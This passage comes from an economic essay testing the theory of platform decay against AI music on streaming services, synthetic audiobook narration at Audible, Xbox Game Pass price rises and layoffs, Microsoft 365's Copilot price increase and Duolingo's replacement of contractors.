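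The AI songs on Deezer are not a sign of platform decay. Outsiders supply them, and the company limits their audience, refuses to pay for fake plays and uses its opposition to AI music to attract customers. Musicians on Deezer may lose a little to fraud that it doesn't catch, but that fraud doesn't reduce the royalties Deezer pays.

Most of the evidence about AI songs on Spotify also suggests that they come from outside uploaders. The extra streams reduce what musicians earn without changing Spotify's third of the revenue, and the company has to pay for filters and reviewers. Spotify can fairly be criticized for being slower than Deezer to keep AI acts out of its recommendations, but there is no sign that it profited from the delay. Its price increases hurt subscribers, but about two-thirds of any increase goes to the music industry, and nothing connects the increases to AI.

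The stronger case against Spotify is Perfect Fit Content, where the company itself chose cheaper music and, by Pelly's account, kept the savings. Musicians who relied on those playlists got worse terms and couldn't easily go elsewhere. But the case fails the fifth test because people made the music, and listeners were free to leave. Spotify's power as a buyer explains the case better than the full theory of enshittification.

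A former Spotify employee told Pelly that AI could be used to produce more of this music, though her reporting doesn't show that Spotify has ordered any AI-generated tracks. In the earlier example, a supplier that stopped paying musicians and generated its piano tracks with AI might accept $60 for them instead of $90, and the service would then keep $390 instead of $360. The independent pianist would still get $45, having already lost those streams to cheap human recordings, but the musicians who made those recordings would lose their pay. Subscribers who play the music while they sleep might never notice the change.

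## Audible and synthetic narration

Unlike Spotify's subscribers, many customers of Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, own libraries that play only in its apps. Authors and narrators depend on Audible too, so if AI narration makes audiobooks worse, many of the people it harms will find it hard to leave. But AI can also narrate books that nobody would have paid a person to read.

### What ties listeners and authors to Audible

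The most useful estimates of Audible's market share come from a lawsuit against it. In 2024 the author Christine DeMaio, who writes as CD Reiss, alleged that Audible accounted for over 60% of American audiobook purchases and Apple for 20%, according to Legal Era. Amazon replied that the market was competitive. Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson calls out Audible's 'awful' new deal for authors* (2026) puts Audible's share at 90% for America and Britain, but its only source is an article on an e-reader news site.

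Copy protection stops Audible's books from playing in rival apps, and removing it can break the same American law that deters people from blocking adverts in phone apps. Listeners can still cancel their membership, keep the app for the books they already have and buy new ones elsewhere. They lose their library only if they stop using Amazon's apps altogether.

Members also pay in advance for credits, which they exchange for books. A proposed class action in Ontario alleges that customers lose unused credits after 12 months or when they cancel (Silvestre, 2026, *Canadians could be eligible in new class action filed against Audible*). Members can avoid the loss by spending their credits first, so the alleged policy is more likely to delay cancellations than to prevent them.

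Many self-publishers sell through the Audiobook Creation Exchange (ACX), Audible's marketplace for hiring narrators and distributing audiobooks. Since May 2026 it has paid royalties of 50% of sales on new titles sold only through Audible, Amazon and Apple, and 30% on other new titles, according to ACX's *How royalties work*. The old rates were 40% and 25%.

Suppose a book could sell 100 copies at $10, 80 of them through those three shops. Exclusivity earns the author $400. Without it, the author earns $240 from the 80 copies and, if other shops pay 60%, $120 from the remaining 20, for a total of $360. The author therefore stays exclusive. At the old rates, both choices would have paid $320. The increase gives more authors a reason to keep their books out of rival shops, which makes those shops less useful to listeners.

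The ACX (2026) contract lasts seven years, but authors who paid their narrator a flat fee can drop exclusivity or leave after 90 days. Authors who share royalties with a narrator, whose income then depends on the same shops as theirs, have to stay exclusive and need the narrator's consent to leave during the first seven years.

Amazon calls its exclusive terms "optional, short-term, and easily terminable", according to MLex's *Amazon files reply in support of dismissing US antitrust claims over audiobooks* (2024). Judge Jennifer Rochon let the lawsuit proceed in June 2025. MLex's *Amazon must face antitrust claims over audiobooks, US judge says* (2025) reports that one reason was that books sell most heavily around their release, so even 90 days of exclusivity can cover much of the period when a book earns money. The judge has not decided whether Audible broke the law.

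### Three kinds of synthetic voice

Amazon launched Virtual Voice in November 2023 to let self-published authors turn their ebooks into audiobooks. It is free for now, but authors need an invitation and can sell the audiobooks only in the United States. Kindle Direct Publishing's *Terms and Conditions for the Beta Version of Audiobooks with Virtual Voice* (2026), which Amazon revised in October, allows authors to set a list price between $3.99 and $14.99 and gives them 40%.

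In May 2025 Audible announced AI narration for publishers, with more than 100 voices in English, Spanish, French and Italian (Publishers Weekly, 2025). It also planned to translate English books into Spanish, French, Italian and German, either by translating the text for a person or synthetic voice to read, or by translating the recording and imitating the original narrator's voice. Publishers can ask linguists to check the translation.

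Narrators can offer a "voice replica", a synthetic copy of their own voice. ACX began inviting them to make replicas in September 2024.

The table compares what self-published authors pay and receive under ACX's new rates and Virtual Voice.

| How the author makes the audiobook | Upfront cost | Author's royalty | Narrator's royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human narrator, flat fee, exclusive | Narrator's fee | 50% | None |
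| Human narrator, flat fee, non-exclusive | Narrator's fee | 30% | None |
| Human narrator, shared royalties | None | 25% | 25% |
| Voice replica, shared royalties | None | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Virtual Voice | None | 40% | No narrator |

Virtual Voice also makes it harder for authors to leave Amazon. Amazon owns the Virtual Voice file, so an author who leaves must make the audiobook again, whereas an author who hires a narrator through ACX owns the copyright in the recording. Authors who enrol the ebook in KDP Select, Amazon's exclusive programme, can't sell any audio edition elsewhere during each 90-day enrolment period. This applies even after they withdraw the synthetic version, according to Kindle Direct Publishing's *Pricing, royalties, and reports for audiobooks*.

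Amazon promised at launch to label every Virtual Voice book, and Audible names voice replicas in the narrator field. According to *Explaining AI narration* (Rijo, 2026), trade guidelines from December 2024 recommend that all retailers identify AI voices in that field and add a label once more than 10% of a voice is synthetic. These labels describe the recording, unlike Spotify's badges for invented artists.

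Audible had over 40,000 titles made with KDP Virtual Voice in May 2024, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *KDP Virtual Voice Beta Has Produced Over 40,000 Audible Titles* (Cader, 2024). A year later, a search on Audible found over 50,000, according to *Audible is expanding its AI-narrated audiobook library*. At that pace the total would now be about 65,000, though authors may have produced them faster as the tools improved.

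### When AI replaces a narrator

An author's choice depends mainly on expected sales. Rijo cites ACX's estimate that narration costs about $200 per finished hour and editing another $200, with 9,300 words to the hour. A 93,000-word novel would cost about $4,000.

Suppose an author has exactly that much to spend and the audiobook sells for $10. Each sale earns the author $5 with a human narrator or $4 with Virtual Voice. Some listeners avoid synthetic voices, so assume the Virtual Voice version sells half as many copies.

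| Expected sales with a human narrator | Author's profit, human | Author's profit, synthetic | Choice without AI | Choice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | –$2,000 | $800 | No audiobook | Synthetic |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Human | Synthetic |
| 2,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 | Human | Human |

AI narration produces an audiobook that would not otherwise exist when a human recording would sell fewer than 800 copies, too few to recover its $4,000 cost. If a human recording would sell between 800 and about 1,330 copies, AI replaces the narrator because the author earns more that way. Above that range, the author still earns more with a human narrator. If listeners came to accept synthetic voices equally, AI would replace narrators on books selling up to 4,000 copies.

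If a narrator agreed to share royalties on the book that sells 400 copies, the author and narrator would get $1,000 each, so the author would prefer the narrator to the $800 from AI. But ACX says most producers need five to seven hours for each finished hour, so the narrator would earn about $14 to $20 an hour, possibly over several years, with no guarantee that the book would sell. Some narrators might accept that. At 100 copies, though, the narrator would get only $250, and the synthetic version is much more likely to be an audiobook that would not otherwise exist.

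Audible's interests differ from the author's. It keeps $5 from each sale of the human version and $6 from each sale of the synthetic one, before its own costs. It gains $1,200 on the smallest book, but its income from the middle one falls from $5,000 to $3,000 unless the people who avoid the synthetic version buy something else from Audible. Replacing a narrator benefits Audible only if the synthetic version sells more than five-sixths as many copies as the human one, or if enough of the lost buyers choose another of its books.

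### How much people listen

Spotify estimated in September 2026 that about one million audiobooks existed, compared with more than 40 million ebooks, Rijo reports. *Large-Scale Automatic Audiobook Creation* (2023) describes an early attempt to narrow this gap, which used synthetic voices to make over 5,000 free audiobooks with about 35,000 hours of speech. At $400 an hour, human narration would have cost about $14 million. Such recordings could be especially valuable to people who can't read print.

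Listeners have shown limited interest so far. In a February 2026 survey of 1,706 spoken-word audio listeners, 61% were willing to try AI narration, down from 70% a year earlier. Only 16% of audiobook listeners had heard an AI-narrated book, according to drwebdomain.blog's *Audio Publishers Association Reports Audiobook Sales Jump 9% to $2.43 Billion* (2026), a copy of the association's press release.

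According to the release, AI narration made up 0.03% of 2025 sales revenue, which works out to about $730,000. If that came from 50,000 Virtual Voice titles, they averaged less than $15 each for the year. Few authors would have spent $4,000 recording such books, so AI appears to have mostly added audiobooks and replaced few narrators.

However, the association's figures come from members that supply data, so they may miss many self-published books. The figures also show 750,000 active titles in 2025, up 43%. A writer for the Self-Publishing Advice Center thinks AI explains much of that growth and finds the 0.03% figure hard to believe. Even if the true share were several times higher, it would still be small.

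Listeners' willingness to try AI narration is weak evidence of its quality. Completion rates would be better evidence, especially if compared between human and synthetic narrations of similar books. Audible already measures how far members get in books from its unlimited-listening catalogue, because authors earn royalties only when a listener passes a set threshold. If it published those figures by type of narration, authors could also estimate how many sales they would lose by using a synthetic voice.

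### What narrators give up

The evidence that narrators are losing work is testimony. *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks* (Weber, 2026) reports voice actors' fears about losing skilled jobs and having their voices cloned. These fears are reasonable, but they don't show how many bookings narrators have lost or how far their fees have fallen. Comparing ACX bookings for short, cheap books with those for expected bestsellers, before and after Virtual Voice, would help measure the loss.

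To create a voice replica, a narrator spends about two and a half hours recording scripts. The narrator then chooses which books the replica may read and corrects its pronunciation and pacing, according to ACX's *Voice Replica Beta Help for Producers*. Narrators can charge per finished hour of audio, share royalties or combine the two.

A narrator receives 12.5% of sales when a book uses their voice replica, half the usual shared royalty. The narrator gains only if the replica cuts the work by more than half without reducing sales, or brings in books they wouldn't have had time to read. The other 12.5% goes to the author, who therefore has a reason to prefer the replica, while Audible's share stays at 50%.

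Narrators who correct a synthetic replica of their own voice resemble Doctorow's reverse centaurs, but they can turn down the work. Audible promises not to use a replica commercially without the narrator's consent, but it may use the recordings to develop its technology. Narrators who take part could therefore help improve technology that competes with them.

Narrators objected when they discovered that a contract with the distributor Findaway Voices let Apple train AI on their audiobooks. Rijo reports that after talks with the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, both companies agreed in February 2023 to stop.

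### Royalty changes without AI

In 2020, before Audible sold synthetic narration, authors objected that it took back their royalties when members returned books. A protest letter gathered more than 12,000 signatures, and Audible agreed to pay royalties on any book returned more than seven days after purchase, according to Publishers Weekly.

The 2026 change affects more of their income. Under the old system, Audible made a separate payment to a book's author each time a member spent a credit on it. In ACX's example, a $30 book earned about $6 at the 40% rate, so Audible valued the sale at roughly $15. The new system divides each member's monthly payment, after taxes and fees, among all the books that count as listened to, in proportion to their list prices.

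Suppose that payment is also worth $15. If the member listens only to the $30 book, its author gets 50%, or $7.50. If the member also listens to two $15 books from the all-you-can-listen catalogue, the first author's royalty halves to $3.75. The author earns less than before whenever more than a fifth of the member's payment goes to other books. Authors can make up the loss if members who chose someone else's book also listen to theirs.

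*ACX and Audible's New Payment Model* (Lynch, 2026) includes Audible's response to concerns about the model. Audible says that authors and narrators who switched earned 26% more in total during their first month or two, and that 64% of them earned more. People who expected to gain may have switched first, so these figures may not predict the results for everyone else. Audible will begin withdrawing books from sale on 1 January 2027 if their owners have not accepted the new terms.

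The fantasy writer Brandon Sanderson, who called the new deal "awful", had kept four novels off Audible in 2022 in protest at its royalties, and Audible then negotiated with him. He had raised a record sum for those novels on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and few authors could afford to keep their books off Audible as he did.

AI could worsen the dilution if synthetic books took a growing share of members' payments, as generated songs can dilute a music royalty pool. Amazon uses a separate fund to pay for all-you-can-listen use of Virtual Voice books, which should limit the effect. Publishers' AI-narrated books may draw on the same payments as human-read ones, but their sales appear tiny.

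Audible therefore has the dependent authors that Doctorow's theory requires, and its listeners have more to lose by leaving than Spotify's do. But the recent change that lowered some authors' pay did not depend on AI, and the synthetic books seem to be mostly extra titles that listeners can ignore. That could change if Audible recommended them ahead of human-read books, or if authors stopped hiring narrators for books that now sell well enough to pay for one.

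## Microsoft's game subscription and its studio layoffs

Customers lose less by leaving Xbox Game Pass, Microsoft's video-game subscription, than by leaving Audible. Those who cancel Game Pass can no longer play hundreds of games, but they never paid to own them.

Since October 2023, Microsoft has bought one of the largest game publishers, raised the price of its game subscription, closed studios, laid off thousands of people and spent heavily on AI. Recent events at Xbox, its games business, can therefore look like platform decay driven by AI, but the fact that these things happened at the same company doesn't show that any of them caused the others.

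### From the merger to the 2026 cuts

Microsoft agreed in January 2022 to buy Activision Blizzard, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty and owns King, maker of the phone game Candy Crush. It completed the $68.7 billion purchase on 13 October 2023. In the table, Ultimate is the most expensive Game Pass plan, and "day-one" games are included in a subscription from the day they go on sale.

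| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Cut 1,900 jobs in its games business |
| May 2024 | Announced the closure of three studios, including Tango Gameworks |
| July 2024 | Raised Ultimate from $16.99 to $19.99 a month and announced a plan without day-one games |
| September 2024 | Cut 650 more games jobs |
| July 2025 | Cut about 9,000 jobs across the company and cancelled several games |
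| October 2025 | Raised Ultimate to $29.99 |
| April 2026 | Lowered Ultimate to $22.99 and stopped including new Call of Duty games on day one |
| July 2026 | Announced 3,200 games job cuts, half of them immediate, and plans to part with four studios |
| September 2026 | Cut a further 268 roles under the same plan and proposed to close the studio Ninja Theory |

The 2026 cuts are the largest in Xbox's history and affect about 20% of its staff, according to *Xbox’s CEO on 3,200 layoffs, four studios cut, and her blunt warning* (Herrera, 2026). *Continuing Our Reset* (Skrebels, 2026) contains a staff memo that put the restructuring at roughly three-quarters complete. Three studios had become independent, two deals for Ninja Theory had fallen through, and talks with staff at another studio, Arkane, were due to last until the end of the year. VGC's *Xbox officially announces more layoffs and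 widespread changes* (2026) reports that Microsoft also merged studios and moved the Halo series to Activision.

### The FTC's complaint about prices

The FTC sued in December 2022 to stop Microsoft's purchase of Activision, arguing mainly that Microsoft could withhold Activision's games from rival consoles and subscription services. In July 2023, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to block the deal, and the FTC appealed.

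In February 2024, during the appeal, the FTC argued in a letter to the court that the 1,900 job cuts contradicted Microsoft's assurances that Activision would operate largely independently. Microsoft replied that Activision had been planning significant cuts before the merger.

In July 2024 Microsoft was replacing a $10.99 Game Pass console plan that included day-one games with Standard, which cost $14.99 and did not include them. The FTC called Standard a "degraded" product that month and said that a worse service at a higher price was the kind of harm it had expected from the merger.

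Microsoft answered that Standard included online multiplayer, which cost subscribers to the old plan another $9.99, for a total of $20.98. Ultimate subscribers would also get Call of Duty on the day of release for the first time.

The $20.98 figure is a poor comparison because Ultimate already offered day-one games and online play for $16.99. Whether players were worse off depended on what they wanted from the subscription.

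| What a console player wanted | Cheapest plan before | Cheapest plan after |
|---|---|---|
| Day-one games, no online play | $10.99 | $19.99 |
| Day-one games and online play | $16.99 | $19.99 |
| A large library and online play, no day-one games | $16.99 | $14.99 |

Call of Duty fans could also gain, because Ultimate cost them $36 more a year but saved them from buying a $70 game. Fortune (2024) reported that existing subscribers to the old console plan could keep it for the time being if they renewed automatically. The plan's withdrawal therefore mainly affected new customers, who could most easily go elsewhere.

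The appeals court upheld Corley's decision on 7 May 2025, and the FTC dropped its remaining case against the merger about two weeks later. The court was reviewing Corley's 2023 decision to let the purchase go ahead, so it did not decide whether the merger had caused the later price rises.

Putting Call of Duty into Game Pass could plausibly have led to October's price increase, because Microsoft gave up sales to subscribers who would otherwise have bought the game. Bloomberg's *Xbox’s Hike on Game Pass Shows Cost of Lost ‘Call of Duty’* (2025) linked the increase to those lost sales and to disappointing subscription revenue. But even if every subscriber would have bought a $70 edition each year, Microsoft would have lost at most $5.83 per subscriber per month, well short of the $10 increase.

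Microsoft had also raised the price of Game Pass Ultimate from $14.99 to $16.99 in July 2023, before it owned Activision. Two months later Sony, its main rival, raised the price of a one-year PlayStation Plus subscription by about a third. The merger may have added to the pressure to raise prices, but it can't explain these earlier increases.

### How subscribers responded

Xbox Wire's *Updates to Xbox Game Pass* (2025) lists the extras Microsoft used to justify the $29.99 price. They included more than 75 games a year on their release day, better streaming and Fortnite Crew, a subscription for players of the online game Fortnite that cost $11.99 a month on its own. A subscriber who already paid for Fortnite Crew would save $1.99 a month overall, but one who wanted none of the extras would pay $120 more a year.

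Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just raised the price of Xbox Game Pass Ultimate* relayed users' reports that the cancellation page had overloaded, though the site couldn't confirm why. Better evidence came in June 2026, when Matthew Ball, Xbox's chief strategy officer, said Game Pass had lost "millions of subscribers" because of the price rise (Hales, 2026, *Xbox "lost millions of subscribers"*). The service had over 35 million subscribers in mid-2025 (Valentine, 2026, *Xbox Game Pass Lost 'Millions Of Subscribers' After 2025 Price Hike*), so a loss of two million would be about 6%, and a loss of seven million would be 20%.

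A price rise can be profitable even if some subscribers leave. If 100 people pay $20 each, a company takes $2,000. At $30 each, 67 people bring in about the same. Ultimate could therefore lose almost a third of its subscribers before its subscription revenue fell, though people who leave may also stop buying games and add-ons from Microsoft.

Microsoft reversed most of the increase six months later. Asha Sharma, who had become Xbox's chief executive in February, said the service had become "too expensive for players", according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft Announces Major Price Changes to Xbox Game Pass* (2026). But subscribers will now have to wait about a year after release for new Call of Duty games, according to Xbox Wire's *Xbox Game Pass Ultimate Price Update* (2026).

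| Terms for Ultimate | Yearly subscription | Subscription plus a new Call of Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | $240 | $240 |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | $360 | $360 |
| Since April 2026 | $276 | $346 |

In *Microsoft lowers Game Pass prices, drops Call of Duty from day-one offerings*, Totilo (2026) pointed out that a $70 game offsets most of the $84 annual saving. People who buy each new Call of Duty save $14 a year compared with the highest price, but still pay $106 a year more than they did before October 2025. Other subscribers pay $36 a year more.

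The price rise may not have started the decline. Xbox Wire's *Next 100 Days* (2026), a staff memo of 10 June, reported that Game Pass was growing again after more than eight months of decline, so the decline must have begun by about 10 October 2025. If growth resumed soon after the April price cut, the decline began in August or earlier, before the price went up. Xbox didn't specify whether it was counting subscribers or revenue.

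### Who could leave Game Pass?

Players can cancel Game Pass, keep their console and buy games one at a time. Those with a PC can use other shops, such as Steam. Moving from Xbox to PlayStation or Nintendo is harder, because a new console costs hundreds of dollars and can't play games bought for the old one. Players' friends may also stay on Xbox. These obstacles make it harder to switch consoles, but not to cancel Game Pass Ultimate.

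Console owners probably find Essential, the cheapest plan, hardest to give up, since most paid games require a subscription for online play. Microsoft left its American price at $9.99 in October 2025. VGC's *Xbox Game Pass Ultimate is increasing in price by 50%* shows that Microsoft raised PC Game Pass by 38%, from $11.99 to $16.49, although PC players can buy games in plenty of other places. A company exploiting lock-in would be more likely to raise the price of Essential and leave PC Game Pass unchanged.

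*Microsoft to cut thousands of jobs, Xbox to be hit hard* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that Microsoft is following Sony and Nintendo in raising console prices. Switching consoles will therefore cost more, which could tie owners more closely to the consoles they already have.

Independent developers also have alternatives, since they can sell a game on PlayStation, Nintendo and Steam while offering it through Game Pass. Undead Labs, one of the studios that left Microsoft, will release its next game on Game Pass through a new publisher. But small studios may depend on the fees Microsoft pays to include their games, and few other subscription services could replace that income. Cutting those fees after studios had come to rely on them would be evidence of Microsoft's power as a buyer, but the layoffs at its own studios are not.

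Game Pass meets the first of the five tests because it connects players with outside developers. The loss of millions of subscribers counts heavily against the second, and the developers' other outlets count against the third. The fourth is easier to pass because subscribers who didn't want the extras got worse terms. But Xbox has gained little from this. It expected a margin of about 3% for the year to June 2026. Over five years, it spent more than $20 billion, while its annual revenue, excluding Activision Blizzard, fell by nearly $500 million.

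### The report about King

The most direct claim that AI replaced Microsoft's game workers concerns King. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that King would lose about 200 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. Later that month, the trade site MobileGamer.biz quoted unnamed King employees who said AI tools were replacing the people who had helped build them. One said King was removing most of its level designers after they had spent months working on tools to make levels faster. The employees said much the same about King's copywriters.

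Phil Spencer, who then ran Microsoft's games business, had told staff that the July cuts would remove layers of management and let the company focus on areas with better prospects for growth. He wrote this before MobileGamer.biz published its story and did not address the claim about AI tools.

The employees were well placed to know what they had built, and they named particular teams. They may have known less about why managers chose those jobs, and anger at losing their work may have affected their account. AI can eliminate a designer's job without doing all of it. If ten designers make 50 levels a week and a new tool doubles their speed, five can make the same number. One could test the report by comparing how many levels King released per designer before and after the cuts, and by checking whether it later hired designers or freelancers to do the same work.

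King's use of AI predates the merger. It bought Peltarion, a Swedish AI company, in 2022, more than a year before Microsoft completed the Activision purchase. Even if AI replaced all 200 people laid off at King, that would explain only about 2% of the 9,000 jobs Microsoft cut that month.

The story also has little to do with Game Pass. Candy Crush is a free phone game downloaded from Apple's and Google's app stores, so King is a producer that depends on other companies' platforms. If AI made its levels worse, players could leave, though they would lose their progress and anything they had bought in the game. King would then be an example of AI replacing creative workers without platform decay.

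### Other reasons for the layoffs

Edwards (2025), in *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive*, put Microsoft's job cuts for the year at 15,000. An "AI drive" could mean that AI was doing the work or that Microsoft wanted to spend the savings on AI. In Microsoft's *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025), chief executive Satya Nadella left both readings open, telling staff that the company needed "a new production function", an economist's term for how a business turns labour and equipment into output.

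Microsoft was more definite a year later. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman, Microsoft's head of personnel, told staff that the 4,800 roles it was cutting, about two-thirds of them in games, "are not being replaced by AI". Coleman added that AI could now do some everyday tasks. The denial covers only the 2026 cuts, so it doesn't settle what happened at King. Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role, but other decisions at Xbox also fit poorly with a switch to AI. For example, Sharma dropped the Gaming Copilot, an AI assistant, from consoles.

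AI spending may have contributed more to the layoffs than AI tools did. Microsoft expected to spend $190 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, which was 61% more than the year before, according to Axios' *Microsoft overhauls Xbox amid broader cuts* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that every investment dollar was now going into AI and data centres. The layoffs can't have paid for much of this. If each of the 3,200 games jobs cost $200,000 a year, cutting them would save $640 million a year, or about 0.3% of the planned spending. But managers who expect high returns from AI may be less patient with a games business that earns 3%.

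AI has also made consoles more expensive to build. By June 2026, Xbox was paying more than four times as much for storage components as it had the previous autumn, and memory prices had risen similarly, a surge Tamsut attributes to AI. Xbox couldn't make enough consoles to meet demand, and Herrera reports that its quarterly hardware revenue fell by 33%. AI could therefore have contributed to layoffs at game studios without doing any of the laid-off workers' jobs.

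Sharma gave a simpler explanation, telling Herrera that "we simply spread ourselves too thin". Xbox had bought studios to supply its subscription with games, but neither the subscription nor the studios grew as fast as it had expected. Xbox's margins were three to ten times lower than those of comparable businesses, according to a memo quoted by the Associated Press (2026). *Xbox's margin crush explained* (Corden, 2026) also blames disappointing releases and poor decisions about Game Pass. As a new chief executive, Sharma has an obvious reason to blame an earlier strategy, but the falling revenue supports this explanation.

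Overlapping jobs after the merger with Activision probably explain some of Microsoft's cuts in 2024. But Sony, which was not part of the merger, cut about 900 PlayStation jobs, or 8% of the total, in February 2024, a month after Microsoft cut a similar share of its games staff. This suggests that at least part of the pressure to cut jobs was common to the whole industry, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

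Debt can lead to the same kind of cost cutting. In September 2025 Electronic Arts (EA), another large game publisher, agreed to be sold for $55 billion, $20 billion of it borrowed, to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the investment firms Silver Lake and Affinity Partners. The Financial Times reported that the investors were counting on AI to cut costs and raise profits. At an assumed rate of 7%, interest on the debt would be $1.4 billion a year, nearly as much as EA's operating profit of about $1.5 billion in its 2025 financial year. EA earns most of its money from its own games, not from connecting players with other developers. Its new owners would have a strong reason to replace artists with cheaper software even if nothing stopped players from leaving.

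## Microsoft 365 and Duolingo: two ways of adding AI to a subscription

Many players who disliked the higher price of Game Pass cancelled. Microsoft 365, the company's subscription to Word, Excel and other office software, is harder to give up because people keep years of work in it and share that work with others. Duolingo, a language-learning app, is about as easy to leave as Game Pass.

Both companies added generative AI to an existing subscription. Microsoft included its AI assistant, Copilot, and charged households more. Duolingo used AI to write and translate lessons, which it had previously paid contractors to do. If lock-in determines whether users put up with such changes, most Microsoft subscribers should have paid the higher price, while Duolingo should have risked losing learners.

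### What holds people to Microsoft 365

File formats are the most familiar obstacle to leaving Microsoft 365, but they matter less than they used to. Collabora Productivity, a British company that sells a rival office suite, told the CMA that its software supports Word, Excel and PowerPoint files.

Users need to do more than open a file, however. A company's budget may depend on small programs that an employee wrote inside Excel years ago. A lawyer and a client negotiating a contract both need to see the same tracked changes. An employee can't switch alone, because the employer chooses the software, and a family may buy whatever the parents use at work.

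The CMA began examining these obstacles in May 2026. *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) says 20 to 30 million people in British organisations, including schools and charities, used Microsoft's productivity software in the 2025 financial year. The CMA is asking whether rival products work properly alongside Microsoft's, and whether bundles and default settings discourage customers from trying them.

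Microsoft (2026) replied that it faces strong competition from Google Workspace and many smaller suites, and that its software uses publicly documented standards. It also pointed out that 48% of the customers of Okta, a company that manages staff log-ins, use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. This shows that organisations can add a rival suite, but those that pay for both have not left Microsoft, and may be paying for both because they can't leave.

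In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft the same "strategic market status" as Google, and attributed Microsoft's strength to "the barriers customers face when switching" (Ingham, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026). Microsoft disagrees. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026), and a designation would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law.

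That investigation leaves out households, whose position is less clear. Someone who only writes letters can use the free web version of Word or a free rival. But someone with 500 gigabytes of photographs in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, has to move nearly all of them before cancelling, because a free account holds only five gigabytes. Many households would therefore accept a small price rise to avoid the trouble of leaving, but not a very large one.

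### The Copilot price rise

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia on 31 October 2024 and in the rest of the world in January 2025. Existing subscribers got it at no extra charge until their next renewal, when the price went up. Microsoft also kept "Classic" plans, which had the old features at the old price and no Copilot.

| Yearly plan | Classic | With Copilot | Difference |
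|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$109 | A$159 | 46% |
| Family, Australia | A$139 | A$179 | 29% |
| Personal, Britain | £59.99 | £84.99 | 42% |

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it misled about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. Microsoft told them about the higher price and their option to cancel in two emails and a blog post, but did not mention the Classic plan. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers could find the plan only by selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one.

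If the ACCC is right, the cancellation page separated subscribers by how easily they could leave. Subscribers saw the old price only if they began to cancel, so those who felt they had to stay never saw it and paid more.

Suppose 100 people pay $109 a year. Thirty of them value Copilot at $60 and are happy to pay $50 extra for it. The other 70 value it at only $10, so the new plan leaves them $40 worse off. Twenty of those 70 would lose less than $40 by moving to other software, so they start to cancel, discover Classic and keep the old price. The remaining 50 would lose more than $40 by leaving, so they pay the extra $50.

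| | Everyone knows about Classic | Only people who start to cancel find it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers paying $159 | 30 | 80 |
| Subscribers paying $109 | 70 | 20 |
| Microsoft's yearly income | $12,400 | $14,900 |

Hiding the plan earns Microsoft another $2,500, all of it from the 50 people who find it hardest to leave. This extra revenue depends on both the hidden plan and the difficulty of leaving. If nothing made it hard to leave, all 70 reluctant subscribers would start to cancel and so find the cheaper plan. If the emails had mentioned Classic, even the most dependent subscriber could have avoided the increase without leaving.

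The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, similarly said that there were "limited substitutes" for the bundle and that many people would not cancel lightly.

### Microsoft's apology and the other investigations

Microsoft first said it was reviewing the claim, according to iTnews' *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote to subscribers in Australia and New Zealand, apologised and accepted that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI. It offered to refund the difference to people who moved to Classic by the end of that year. In apologising for unclear emails, Microsoft did not admit to deliberate concealment, which is the more serious part of the ACCC's case.

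The number of people who accepted the offer would be a useful measure of harm. Subscribers learned from the letter that they could switch to a cheaper plan without leaving, so those who did had presumably been paying for something they didn't want.

Microsoft could have gained at most A$108 million to A$135 million a year, if all 2.7 million subscribers paid an extra A$40 or A$50. The actual figure must be lower, since some subscribers wanted Copilot and others found the Classic plan. The ACCC is seeking refunds as well as penalties. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit, whichever is greater, or 30% of turnover during the breach if the court can't determine the benefit.

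European authorities have raised similar concerns. Italy's competition authority opened a case in June 2026, alleging that Microsoft presented the change in fragments and made the more expensive plan the default (Vinciguerra, 2026, *L'Antitrust accende un faro sull'abbonamento a Microsoft 365*). The CMA opened a consumer-law case on 27 July, separate from its investigation of business software. It has made no finding and has promised an update by the end of the year (CMA, 2026, *Microsoft*).

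Before Copilot, Microsoft had given the CMA formal undertakings about the automatic renewal of Xbox memberships and offered refunds to some players.

AI therefore prompted the price rise, but may not have been the whole reason for it. In its October 2024 blog post, Microsoft justified the increase partly by the value it had added "over the past decade". Yet it still sold those improvements for A$109 to anyone who began to cancel, so the other A$50 can only have been for the new AI features.

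Microsoft's extra revenue did not depend on any creative worker losing a job. The new plans included Designer, an image generator that may reduce work for some illustrators, but Microsoft would have collected the extra money even if nobody had used it.

Microsoft told the CMA that, for organisations, Copilot is an optional extra that administrators control. Large organisations are probably more dependent on Microsoft than households are, so lock-in alone can't explain why households got the more expensive plan by default. Better information may have protected businesses, since a company with a purchasing department would notice a 46% increase and ask what it was for.

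Clear information about a cheaper plan helps subscribers only while that plan exists. Microsoft has closed Classic to new customers, according to The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026), and the ACCC warns that Microsoft could change the remaining options at any time. If Microsoft withdrew Classic from existing subscribers too, they would have only the choice that the emails described, and only their ability to leave would limit the price.

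### Duolingo's contractors and its "AI-first" memo

Duolingo gives away most of its lessons and earns most of its money from subscribers who pay to remove adverts and limits on practice. It had long used contractors to write and translate exercises. At the end of 2023 it stopped using about 10% of them, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that AI was part of the reason. One former contractor wrote on Reddit that the remaining translators would mainly check AI output, much like Doctorow's reverse centaur.

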